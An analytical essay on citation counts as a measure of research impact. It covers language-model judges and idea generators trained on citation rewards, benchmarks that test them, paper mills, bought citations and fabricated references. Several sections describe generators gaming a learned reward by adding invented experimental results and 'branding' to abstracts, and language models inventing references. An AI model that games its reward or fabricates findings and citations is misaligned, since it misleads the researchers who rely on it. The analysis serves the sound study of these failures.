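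A more basic weakness of the labels is that they can only count the citations a paper has received so far, while Tong and colleagues define impact as all the citations it can ever be expected to receive. A paper from 2024 has had about two years at most to collect citations, and in the citation-delay model an important paper can be far behind a minor one at that point. The judge then learns to rank the important paper lower. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

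### A generator rewarded by the judge

The second stage trains another language model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. It receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It does this eight times for each paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other, 28 comparisons in all. The reward is the idea's win rate:

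$$\text{reward}=\frac{W}{G-1}$$

Here $G$ is the number of ideas, and $W$ is the number of comparisons the idea wins. An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7, or about 0.71. The average reward is always 0.5, however good or bad the eight ideas are, so the generator learns which of its own ideas the judge prefers, but not whether any of them is worth doing. For this stage, Tong and colleagues used a smaller judge that had scored 77.3% on the test, rather than the one that had scored 82.7%.

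They then asked three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which of two ideas would get more citations, and took the majority vote. The larger trained generator's ideas beat those from its untrained version 81.5% of the time on 200 new papers and 83.0% of the time on 200 papers from later in 2025.

Most of this improvement didn't depend on the citation data. Tong and colleagues also trained the same generator with a judge that had never been trained on citations. This generator's ideas beat the untrained generator's 73.0% of the time on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second. No improvement would mean 50%, so training against an ordinary language model's predictions of what gets cited produced about 23 of the 31.5 points gained on the first set.

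The trained generator won 61.0% of comparisons against ideas from GPT-5.2, 58.5% against ideas from GLM-5 and 43.0% against ideas from Gemini 3 Pro. These three models were also the evaluators, so each voted on its own ideas, which may have affected the result if models tend to prefer their own writing.

### Five classes of impact

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, scored ideas one at a time instead of in pairs. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers published from 2010 to 2024. They divided each paper's citations by its age in years and used this rate to sort the papers into five classes. Papers in the lowest class had at most about 0.32 citations a year, and those in the highest had 40 or more. A six-year-old paper with 60 citations has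 10 a year and falls in the middle of the five classes.

Their reward model picked the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. It was within one class of the right one 90.6% of the time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual classes was 0.756, which is high for a prediction from a short description that includes no results.

However, some of that accuracy probably comes from the choice of goal. The classes correct for a paper's age but not for its subfield, so the model can do well by learning that papers on image recognition get more citations than papers on network simulation. Kale and colleagues criticise Tong and colleagues for comparing papers with different goals, which rewards this kind of shortcut. But Kale and colleagues' own data have only one idea for each extracted goal, so the 48.0% accuracy doesn't measure how well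 the model ranks several ideas for the same goal. The generator's training depends on that ranking, because it scores groups of four ideas for a single goal.

Kale and colleagues first trained their generator to imitate the ideas in real papers, then rewarded it for ideas that the reward model put in a higher class. They showed three OpenAI models a goal, the original paper's idea and the generated idea, and asked whether the generated idea was impactful by comparison. A majority of the three judged 30.66% of ideas impactful for the original model, 26.61% after imitation training and 51.66% after training with the citation reward.

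The three evaluators agreed that the last version was best but disagreed enormously about how good it was.

| Evaluator | Judged impactful before training | Judged impactful after the citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 51.66% |

GPT-5.1, the newest of the three, rejected four out of five ideas even after training. The 51.66% figure is therefore useful for comparing versions of the generator, but it doesn't mean half the ideas would have had an impact.

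In both studies, the only evidence that the ideas improved comes from language models' judgments. Tong and colleagues say they did not test the ideas in experiments, and propose carrying out some of them in future work. Kale and colleagues call their assessment only an approximation of real scientific usefulness. Neither study reports a generated idea that became a paper, so there were no citations to count. The systems have learned to produce ideas that other models predict will be cited, which is at least two steps away from uptake.

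### A test with closer pairs

IdeaRewardBench, the benchmark that Xin and colleagues built for research ideas, includes an independent test of the citation-trained judge. The benchmark has 827 pairs of ideas from closely matched papers with very different citation rates, 1,580 pairs from conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and 100 pairs in which two AI researchers chose the better idea. Half of those 100 pairs match a human idea with an AI idea, and the rest contain two AI ideas.

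The judge scored 60.6% on the citation pairs, the best result among the 23 existing methods tested but far below the scores Tong and colleagues had reported. It scored 51.6% on the conference pairs, which can't be distinguished from guessing. It agreed with the experts on only 20% of the pairs with one human idea and one AI idea.

| Test | Judge's score | Score from guessing | What separates the two items |
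|---|---|---|---|
| Citation pairs, Tong and colleagues | 82.7% | 25% | At least twice the citations and a lead of at least 32 |
| Conference review pairs, Tong and colleagues | 88.5% | 25% | One from the best-rated tenth, one from the worst-rated tenth |
| Citation pairs, Xin and colleagues | 60.6% | 50% | At least twice the citation rate, on nearly the same topic |
| Conference pairs, Xin and colleagues | 51.6% | 50% | Accepted or rejected, with review scores at least 0.5 apart |
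| Human idea or AI idea | 20% | 50% | Expert choice |
| AI idea or AI idea | 52% | 50% | Expert choice |

The 20% is based on only 50 pairs, but it is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be bad luck. The judge must have had a systematic preference that the experts didn't share. Xin and colleagues interpret scores well below 50% on this test as a bias towards AI-generated content, which suggests that the experts mostly chose the human ideas.

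The 52% may matter more for the generator, because during training the judge only chooses between AI ideas, and on those its rate of matching the experts' choices was close to chance. The experts weren't predicting citations, so the judge could still have been right about those. But general language models matched the experts far more often on the same 50 pairs. GPT-5.5, for instance, did so 82% of the time.

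### Does topic popularity explain the drop?

One explanation for the fall from 82.7% to 60.6% is that the judge had mostly learned which topics are popular. Of two computer vision papers in the same arXiv subcategory, one might be about image generation, which thousands of people work on, and the other about counting seeds. A judge can usually pick the right paper in such a pair from the popularity of the topics alone. Xin and colleagues remove most of this information by pairing only papers with a textual similarity above 0.95.

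Tong and colleagues ran their own test of this explanation on 245 pairs of papers with a similarity of at least 0.70. They also tested 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist was linked to both papers. Training on citations still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across both tests and two sizes of judge, so the judge learned something besides broad topics and famous names. But the pairs may still have differed a lot in how fashionable their exact topics were. The two teams also measured similarity with different models, so 0.70 on one scale can't be compared directly with 0.95 on the other.

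The tests also differ in what the judge reads. Tong and colleagues give it the original title and abstract, which usually report results and name the new method. Xin and colleagues give it a description of the idea with the results, the authors and any invented names removed. A large reported improvement is a good clue to future citations, and the judge would lose that clue even if its success had nothing to do with topics. Xin and colleagues also use only recent AI papers, while the judge was trained mostly on physics. Tong and colleagues trained judges of several sizes, so the one Xin and colleagues tested may not be the one that scored 82.7%.

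The fall from 82.7% to 60.6% looks smaller than it is because the first score used a stricter rule. An answer counted towards the 82.7% only if it was right with the pair shown in both orders, which the 60.6% did not require. If the judge had seen each pair only once, it would have scored at least 82.7% on average.

The way papers were selected may be enough to explain the drop on the conference pairs. Tong and colleagues had compared some of a conference's best-rated submissions with some of its worst-rated, and the median gap in review scores was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Xin and colleagues used pairs in which the gap could be as small as 0.5 points. Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, review scores had almost no correlation with later citations, so a judge trained on citations has little chance of separating submissions of similar quality.

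Topic popularity is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect. A direct test would show the judge the same closely matched pairs once with the original abstracts and once with the stripped descriptions. If it scored about 60% both times, the loss of topic clues would be the likely cause. If it scored about 80% with the abstracts, the likely cause would be the removal of results and names.

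Closely matched pairs can be judged. Xin and colleagues had two AI researchers rank 50 of the citation pairs from the stripped descriptions, and after discussion their choices matched the citation record 84% of the time. They may have recognised some of the papers, since a specialist would know the most cited work of the past 18 months even without its name. Xin and colleagues also trained their own model, IdeaReward, on a mix of review decisions, citations and artificial examples. Its better version reached 72.4% accuracy on the citation pairs and 67.8% on the conference pairs.

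### Ideas that already exist

Like citations, predicted uptake is a weak measure of novelty. Xin and colleagues took 50 ideas from papers published between January and October 2025, removed the identifying details, and asked four AI evaluators how novel the ideas were. A good evaluator should have rejected all 50, because the papers were already public.

All four systems often failed. ARIS, which searches the web, did best but still rated 42% of the ideas as novel. It found the original paper in 48% of cases, while InnoEval, which also searches the web, found it in only 14%. Intern-Atlas, which searches a database of research methods and the links between them, found the original paper for 80% of the ideas but still rated all 50 as novel. It evidently didn't use the papers it found when it set the scores.

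The citation-trained judge was not part of this test, but there is no reason to expect it to do better. Its task is to pick the paper with more citations, which does not penalise copying. If a generator reworded a paper that had 500 citations, it would be reasonable to predict a high count for the copy, because the original got one. An evaluator who uses predicted uptake to choose among AI ideas therefore needs a separate check for novelty.

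### Scoring ideas by their neighbours

A different way to estimate the uptake of an idea is to look at real papers that resemble it. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* did this for 219,655 ideas from combinations of five agent designs and five language models. Each idea started from five published papers. Its score was the average for the 20 most similar human papers in the same research area, none of them newer than the starting papers. The score for each human paper was

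$$s_p=\log(1+c_p)-\bar{\ell}$$

where $c_p$ is the paper's citation count and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average of $\log(1+c)$ for other papers from the same area and year. An average paper scores 0.

The AI ideas scored 0.387 on average, and later human papers that cited the starting papers scored 0.492. The 21.3% figure is the difference between these scores, 0.105, divided by 0.492. But the scores are logarithms measured relative to an average paper, so this does not mean 21.3% fewer citations. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a difference of 0.105 corresponds to roughly 10% fewer citations.

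Even the smaller figure is doubtful, because the paper is inconsistent about how the human papers were scored. According to the definition of the measure, they were scored by their neighbours, like the AI ideas, but according to the caption of the results table, they were scored by their own citations. The second method would be unfair to the AI ideas. A paper's own score had a correlation of only about 0.16 with the average score of its neighbours, so a group of well-cited papers would usually score much lower if judged by its neighbours. If the second method was used, the difference in scoring could explain some or all of the gap.

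The averages are also hard to reconcile, because the five agent designs score between 0.411 and 0.427, all above the overall average of 0.387. An ordinary average can't be lower than every group score that goes into it, so the overall figure must have been calculated in some other way. The scores by design imply a shortfall of 13% to 16%, not 21.3%.

Ideas from GPT-5.4, the strongest language model in the study, did not score below the human papers (0.472 against 0.464). However, the study tested it on only a small sample with starting papers from 2022, and it may have learned about later research in its training. Still, the other four models were much smaller, so the average is weak evidence of what the best current systems would propose.

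*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) instead evaluates ideas against later papers. It limits an idea generator to literature from before a cutoff date, looks for papers published after it that match the generator's ideas, and scores each idea by the citations and publication venues of its matches. A generator that could search the literature scored much higher than one that couldn't, but ratings from a language model used as a judge showed no significant difference between them. Ideas that the language model rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores.

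Scoring generated ideas by whether later papers pursued them is closer to measuring real uptake, because somebody had to think the idea worth pursuing. But an excellent idea that nobody happened to try scores nothing, and a generator can score well by proposing what researchers were about to do anyway. Low scores for novel ideas are therefore partly a result of the method. If the language model learned about the later papers in training, it may also be reproducing their ideas instead of predicting them.

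### Goodhart's law and citation rewards

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but the same problem arises whenever a system is trained to maximise an imperfect measure.

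The milder form of the problem requires no trickery. If somebody generates many ideas and picks the one with the highest predicted uptake, the winner will partly be an idea that the predictor overrates. Suppose that predicted and actual citations both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of $r$. Then

$$\text{expected advantage of the winner}=r\times z_n$$

where $z_n$ is how far the highest of $n$ predictions lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 1,000 ideas, $z_n$ is about 3.24. With a correlation of 0.166, the figure for the neighbour-based score on its ordinary scale, the winner can be expected to lie only about 0.54 standard deviations above the average in actual citations. Its predicted score would suggest 3.24.

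The winner's expected advantage in quality is smaller still. In REF 2021, the correlation between citations and expert grades for mathematics papers was 0.35. If the predictor's scores are related to quality only through citations, the advantage is 0.54 × 0.35, or about 0.19 standard deviations. This is still better than picking an idea at random, and it takes almost no resources.

Training can do more damage than selection, because the generator can change what it writes. The correlations above come from papers whose authors weren't trying to raise a predicted score. Suppose a judge has learned that papers on rust-proof coatings get more citations when the abstract reports that the coating lasts twice as long. A human author normally has to run the test before writing that sentence, so the sentence is evidence that the coating works. A generator can add it to any abstract without running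 the test. If the judge scores those abstracts higher, training makes such sentences more common, and they stop being evidence that the coatings work.

The published examples contain sentences of this kind. One abstract from Tong and colleagues' trained generator describes experiments in mathematics, coding and scientific problem-solving that nobody had run, and reports that the new method recovered more correct answers. The untrained generator also made up findings for the same starting paper, so the citation reward can't be the original cause, but it does nothing to discourage invented results. In one example from Kale and colleagues, the generator trained on the citation reward names its method and claims state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, while the untrained generator does neither. A single example can't establish a trend, and Kale and colleagues argue that the trained generator's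 ideas are also more concrete and detailed.

One evaluator, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the trained generator's idea over the untrained one's and described the winner as more elegant and "better-branded". Branding probably does attract citations, so the choice may correctly predict them, but it also rewards something other than scientific value.

Both teams penalised the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour, and assessed the ideas with different language models from the one that supplied the reward. Kale and colleagues also used separate sets of papers for the reward model and the generator. These steps reduce the risk that the generator exploits a quirk of the reward model, but they don't help when the evaluators share its weakness, for example if they also treat invented results as real.

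The evaluators may be more reliable than the judge at comparing human ideas with AI ideas. In the test by Xin and colleagues, GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 79% of these pairs, while the citation-trained judge agreed on 20%. Models like GPT-5.5 may therefore catch some of the judge's mistakes. But Xin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to review the ideas, while Tong and colleagues asked their evaluators only which idea would get more citations, so the evaluators may not have used that ability.

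A reward that combines several signals should be harder to exploit, because a trick that raises predicted citations may lower the predicted review score. IdeaReward attempts this, and it agreed with the experts on at least 98% of pairs of one human and one AI idea. However, some of its training examples treat human ideas as better than AI ideas. When Xin and colleagues built 60 pairs in which the AI idea was stronger, its accuracy was between 71% and 77%. So it does more than detect whether a human or an AI wrote an idea, but a generator trained on it might still get some of its reward for sounding human.

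Even a perfect prediction of citations would be a questionable training target. A paper's citations depend on how many people work on its topic, so training a generator to maximise them rewards it for staying in crowded fields. AI ideas already tend to stay close to existing work. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, only 10.5% of them contained a question that was missing from their starting papers, and ideas within a research area were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. If many laboratories used the same predictor to choose topics, their papers would cite each other and the predictions would come true, whether or not the topics deserved the attention. An idea like Erdős and Rényi's random networks, which no field needed for four decades, would earn almost no reward.

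Predicted uptake can still help sort existing work. The best judge of Tong and colleagues scored 89.7% on mathematics papers, its highest score in any field, and could be used to suggest which of several hundred manuscripts to read first. The ranking would be most trustworthy if the manuscripts came from a system that had never been trained on such predictions. Once a laboratory rewards its models for a high predicted count, that count reflects the training more than the value of the mathematics.

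Testing whether citation rewards produce better research would require a trial like the one by Si and colleagues, in which researchers carried out ideas without knowing their source. The organizers could draw ideas at random from a generator before and after training, have researchers spend the same effort on each, and publish all the results, including failures. This would take at least as much work as the earlier trial, plus several years for citations to arrive, and the trial would be worthless if anyone manipulated the counts in the meantime.

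## Manipulated citations and citations written by machines

In May 2026 The Verge reported on a 2017 statistical methods paper that had a few dozen citations and then suddenly gained hundreds. The method forecasts disease rates from age, calendar year and year of birth. The new citations came from papers that applied it to the Global Burden of Disease Study, a public collection of worldwide estimates of illness and death. These papers follow a formula: pick a disease and a region, download the estimates, extend the trend and write it up.

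Their authors had no obvious stake in the method and apparently did use it. But the surge mostly shows that the method is convenient for people who need a publication. A citation is good evidence of significance only if the citing paper was worth writing, so a literal count, which would treat the surge as uptake and as a better kind than a passing mention, would be misleading.

### The surge in formulaic papers

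The best-documented case concerns the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which collects interviews and medical tests from a sample of Americans. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that each used the survey to link one predictor, such as a nutrient, to one health condition. An average of four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 by 9 October.

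Many of these findings are probably false. Suchak and colleagues found that researchers used only some of the survey's years or participants without a clear reason, and did not allow for the number of possible links. If researchers test 1,000 pairs of predictors and conditions that have no real connection, about 50 will look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, and each can become a paper.

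The surge extends well beyond one survey. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, examined 36 health datasets and found nine with signs of exploitation by paper mills. Papers using those nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. The 2025 total includes good research, and the earlier trend would account for about 11,400 of the papers, leaving 11,577 unexplained. It is hard to tell whether paper mills or individuals working alone with a language model produced them.

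If each extra paper has 40 references, the extra papers add about 460,000 citations in one year. If 2% of the extra papers cite the same methods paper, it gains about 230 citations, which is roughly how many the 2017 paper gained.

Formulaic papers can also be mistaken for independent follow-up. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counted papers on the NHANES health survey that repeated another paper's combination of predictor and health condition. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three combinations had six papers each. Because all six papers on a combination draw on the same survey, they would share any fault in its data, so if they agreed, that would be weaker evidence than a finding with five independent replications.

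### Citations for sale

Some citations exist only because somebody paid for them. In *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) invented a scientist to test how easily citations can be manipulated. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers and posted them on preprint servers. Each paper cited the other 19, so Google Scholar counted 380 citations and gave the scientist an h-index of 19. They also bought 50 citations for $300. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) documents planted papers on another site where researchers share their work, and describes the practice in its subtitle as "blatant and effective".

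Paper mills can sell citations along with papers. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé says in a news report reposted by NYU that mills can insert citations into the papers they sell. According to *Fake publications in biomedical science*, a paper costs between $1,000 and $25,000, and mills have offered journal editors a "citation booster" as a bribe. If an editor accepts a mill's papers, the mill cites a journal of the editor's choice in its other papers. Mills have many papers in which to place such citations. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers in the past 20 years.

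In other schemes, authors trade citations. An account in For Better Science's *the citation payola* (2025) describes agents who keep a pool of papers from many groups of authors. If a group does its share of citing, the other groups cite its paper, and the agent promises a specific number of citations, such as 30 in the next year. The groups don't have to meet, and each citing paper may be real research.

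Universities can put similar pressure on their staff. Retraction Watch's *Editor-in-chief resigns amid probes of alleged citation manipulation, data errors* quotes a 2022 memo from the president of a university in Riyadh. The memo refers to a requirement to cite three or four relevant publications in each paper, with the stated aim of increasing citations of the university's work. Because the cited papers were supposed to be relevant, someone who read only the finished article might not notice anything odd.

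A few false citations are accidental. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (2025) describes indexing errors that credit citations to the wrong article, often one in the same journal and year. An article numbered 1 in its volume can be credited with citations meant for many others.

### Many citations and few readers

Papers with bought citations sometimes have few readers for their citation counts, because the buyer pays for references, not readers. In 2026 the statistician Adrian Barnett and colleagues looked for this pattern in 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact cancer journals. Using a version of BERT that detects features of retracted paper-mill articles, they flagged 4,085 papers (12.3%). According to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), the flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations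 than the others within one to three years, but had fewer readers and fewer online visits.

According to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, flagged papers also often cited one another. In two journals, 57% of citations came from flagged papers. The report quotes Adam Day, who founded a company that screens for paper mills, warning that earlier research had found false positives with BERT. Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 papers may be genuine, but this wouldn't change the overall pattern.

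That reply is convincing if the errors are random, because genuine papers in the flagged group would make the two groups more alike. It is less convincing if the classifier tends to flag papers on fashionable molecules, because those papers would have more citations anyway. But fashionable papers should also have more readers, and the flagged papers had fewer. *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact* (2025) cites several studies in which the number of people who saved a paper in a popular reference manager predicted its later citations, so a paper with many citations and few readers is unusual.

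The citation gap was widest in the first years after publication and then narrowed. A two-year citation window is therefore the easiest to manipulate, and also the one an impatient evaluator of AI results is most likely to use. Many citations with few human visitors may also stop being a clue to manipulation, because useful papers might show the same pattern if researchers increasingly have AI systems search and summarise the literature.

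### Patents, policy documents and guidelines

Even citations that suggest practical use, such as those in patents, policy documents and clinical guidelines, can go to questionable research. McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research as a case for funder due diligence*, examined nearly 2,000 publications linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) explains that this was an authorship-for-sale scheme and not a real network of scientists. Patents had cited 480 of the publications, policy documents 57 and clinical guidelines 12.

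The patent figure is about 24%, which is high. As a rough comparison, *Machine Learning to Promote Translational Research* (2024) found that patents had cited 3,026 of 43,091 British papers on dementia, or 7%. The two groups differ in topic, age and country, so this doesn't mean the scheme's papers were three times as attractive to inventors, but looking at patent citations clearly wouldn't have screened them out.

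It is less clear how many of the findings were false, since a paper can report a sound experiment even if someone bought a place on its author list. It is also unclear what the dataset contains. Retraction Watch says every publication in it has at least one coauthor who named the network as an affiliation, but *Beyond Retractions* (2026), an earlier study of the same scheme, found only 120 papers that named it. The larger set may include other work by the same people.

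Still, McIntosh's figures are a reason not to treat a citation in a patent or clinical guideline as adoption. An inventor can cite a paper in a patent without repeating the experiment, and nobody has to manufacture the invention. Reese Richardson, who studies scientific publishing, told JMIR that paper mills sell patents as well as papers. A guideline has more influence on patients, but it may cite a paper only as background. An evaluator would need to know whether the recommendation would have been different without the paper.

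Guidelines usually rely on systematic reviews, which collect the studies on a question. *Beyond genuine collaboration* reports that only about 0.15% of systematic reviews from 2013 to 2024 directly cited a retracted paper-mill article. This is mildly reassuring, but the figure excludes paper-mill articles that journals haven't retracted. McIntosh traced 278 authors involved in the scheme and found that over 90% continued to publish after it became public in 2022.

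### References that a language model picks

A citation can also be misleading when nobody is cheating. If an author asks a language model for relevant papers and pastes in the answer, the citations reflect the model's bias towards papers that are already famous.

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How deep do large language models internalize scientific literature and citation practices?*, measured a language model's preference for highly cited papers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. The model produced 274,951 references without a search tool, and they matched about 43% of these to real publications. About 90% of the matched references were among the top 10% most cited for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the top-1% share in the papers'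 actual reference lists.

Suppose authors choosing their own references give 30% of them to the top 1% of papers, and a language model gives those papers 60%. If the model picks one reference in five, the top papers' share becomes 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36%. Without any change in the research itself, the top papers then get a fifth more citations and all the others get about 9% fewer.

The model's choices still matched the topics of the papers about as closely as the real references did, and they included fewer self-citations. GPT-4o is an old model, and a system that searches the literature may behave differently. But *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* found a strong concentration in every model it tested, and published papers show some evidence of the effect, described below.

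A model's memory is an even worse guide to new AI-generated results. Without a search tool, a model can't recommend a theorem published after its training ended, however important the theorem is. A search tool makes this possible, but a result from a famous laboratory will have an advantage in the tool's ranking.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models also invent references. *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to *The Lancet* from Maxim Topaz and colleagues, defines a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication. Their audit covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

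Most of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an extreme case, a 2025 paper on a narrow surgical technique in which 60% of the 30 references the audit checked were invented. Each invented reference had a plausible title and the names of real urologists.

A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), produced much higher numbers. It searched several databases for 111 million references. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models.

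| | *The Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Nearly 2.5 million indexed in PubMed | 2.5 million from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central |
| What it counts | Individual references judged to be fabricated | Unmatched references above the earlier baseline |
| Result | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers, from 2023 to early 2026 | An estimated 146,932 references in 2025 alone |

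The different collections explain only part of this gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Even the smallest rise would mean one paper in 50, about nine times the *Lancet* figure for 2025. The *Lancet* audit probably missed cases because it had to classify references one by one. The baseline method could overcount if authors began citing more sources that databases don't cover. Both audits found a steep rise, though, and the true rate probably lies between their estimates.

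A fabricated reference doesn't add to any real paper's citation count, so it doesn't directly distort measures of uptake. But it shows that the author didn't check that reference and may not have checked the others. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the valid references in the affected papers with the references in similar papers. The affected papers' valid references tended to be to work by more productive and more influential authors, as would be expected if a language model had chosen many of them.

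Invented papers can acquire a citation record. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they couldn't trace to any publication, though other papers already cited them. Review doesn't reliably remove invented references. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still there when a journal published the paper.

Topaz and colleagues recommend automatic checks of references before peer review, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). These checks take little effort and are worth doing. But an author who gets a warning can replace the invented reference with a real paper without reading it. The replacement would count as uptake of that paper, and the evidence of careless citing would be gone.

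### Whether human uptake is still identifiable

One response would be to count only citations from papers that people wrote without AI, but there are few of those left in biomedicine. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated the share from words that became unusually common after ChatGPT appeared. If a fraction $\beta$ of papers had help from a language model, then

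$$\beta\ge\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

where $q$ is the share of papers that contain a given word and $p$ is the share expected from the trend before ChatGPT. In December 2025, half of the abstracts contained the word "these", when the earlier trend predicted 33%. So at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, had help. One word gives a weak bound, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore combined many words, until nearly every paper contained at least one and the bound came close to the true value. For full papers in PubMed Central, they estimated 77% for 2025 as a whole and 89% for December.

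The method assumes that people's own vocabulary would have kept to its old trend, which becomes less certain every year as they pick up habits from AI text. Detection also can't separate text that a model generated from text that it only polished, as Andrew Gray of University College London points out in a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*. A surgeon who uses a result in an operation and has a model correct the grammar of the report should still count as a human user.

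Excluding AI-assisted papers would also distort the count by country. In 2025, an estimated 28% of papers from the UK and 85% of papers from South Korea were AI-assisted. A perfect filter would keep 72% of the British papers and 15% of the Korean ones, so a result popular in South Korea would appear to have about a fifth of the uptake of one equally popular in the UK.

Comparing passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that in December 2025 AI helped write 68% of discussion sections and 59% of introductions, but only 32% of methods sections. Authors often cite long strings of references in introductions and discussions to put their work in context. A citation in a methods section is therefore somewhat more likely to reflect a person's choice, though the paper from 2017 shows that such a choice can mean very little.

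We can no longer practically tell from the text of a citing paper whether people have used a result. A better test is whether a person or team with a real purpose would have done something different without the result. This test applies whether a person or a machine wrote the citation. It also covers cases where an AI agent uses a theorem to solve a problem that its user needs solved.

### Excluding related authors

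The easiest remedy is to ignore citations from the producer, the producer's coauthors and colleagues at the same institution. This would remove all 380 citations among the invented scientist's papers, the citations requested in the Riyadh memo, and those between papers in OpenAI's October release.

Discounting citations from past collaborators does much less about commercial schemes, because the participants are usually strangers. *Beyond genuine collaboration* reports that researchers associated with paper mills tend to have coauthors who rarely publish with each other. An agent with a large citation pool can also match groups that have no visible connection. A strict rule also works poorly in small fields, where nearly everyone who could use a result has worked with its author at some point.

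Patterns across many papers can reveal some of what the exclusion rule misses. *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (2026) looked for journals that receive suspiciously many citations from one other journal, and compared its flags with cases where the analytics company Clarivate had suppressed a journal's metrics. Flagged pairs had independent signs of trouble far more often than similar unflagged pairs. However, Clarivate names few such pairs, and a check on its 2024 and 2025 lists involved only six journals and did not produce a statistically significant result. Many flags also have innocent explanations, such as a scientific society with two related journals. The study concludes that experts should review the flags, but this takes specialist time that citation counts were supposed to save.

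### Asking how a paper uses the result

Another remedy is to classify each citation by its purpose. *Micropublications* (2013) proposed an early version of this idea, in which authors cite a specific claim instead of a whole paper, but thirteen years later most papers still cite whole documents. Under the proposal, a biologist who writes that the drug rapamycin blocks a certain protein would link to that statement in an earlier article. Readers could then follow the chain of links to the experiment and see which claims later work rested on.

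Software can do some of the classification instead. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, for example, used it to separate method citations of AlphaFold 2 from background ones. This helps filter out courtesy mentions, but the formulaic papers would still pass because they do use the method they cite. A language model can also write "we build on the approach of" in front of any reference. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* argues for checking whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, not only whether the source exists. Zhao and colleagues consider this the harder problem and say reliable methods are still being developed.

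Another option is to give more weight to citations from prestigious journals, as some existing metrics do, but this would also give more weight to citations from any flagged papers in those journals. In the cancer study, 19 of the 20 high-impact journals had published at least one flagged paper.

### Checking that follow-up needs the result

A stricter test is whether the later work still holds without the result. In mathematics this test can be almost exact. Visser's proof about primes between eighth powers, for example, would have failed without OpenAI's 7/8 bound. If both results are in Lean, a program can trace the dependence. The evaluator would have to consider what the author needed at the time, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

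In laboratory science, the answer is usually a matter of degree. A structural biologist who starts from an AlphaFold prediction might have solved the structure without it a year later, and an evaluator has to estimate that delay. The formulaic papers did need a forecasting method, so in that sense the 2017 paper passes the test. An evaluator must therefore also ask whether the later work mattered to anyone. That question could be repeated for paper after paper forever, so in practice it has to end with a use outside the chain, such as a working product, or with an expert's opinion.

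This limits the claim that uptake can replace expert panels. The test is most useful where the expert's task is narrow. For example, experts can more easily judge whether a proof depends on a theorem than how important the theorem is.

### Auditing a sample by hand

Nobody can apply these tests to every citation, but a random sample is often enough. Suppose an evaluator reads 100 of a result's citing papers and finds that 30 of them really needed it. The standard error is

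$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{100}}\approx0.046$$

so the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. The precision is about the same whether the result has 1,000 citations or 50,000, so an audit gains nothing in difficulty when a seller adds more fakes. If the fakes are most of the total, the share simply falls.

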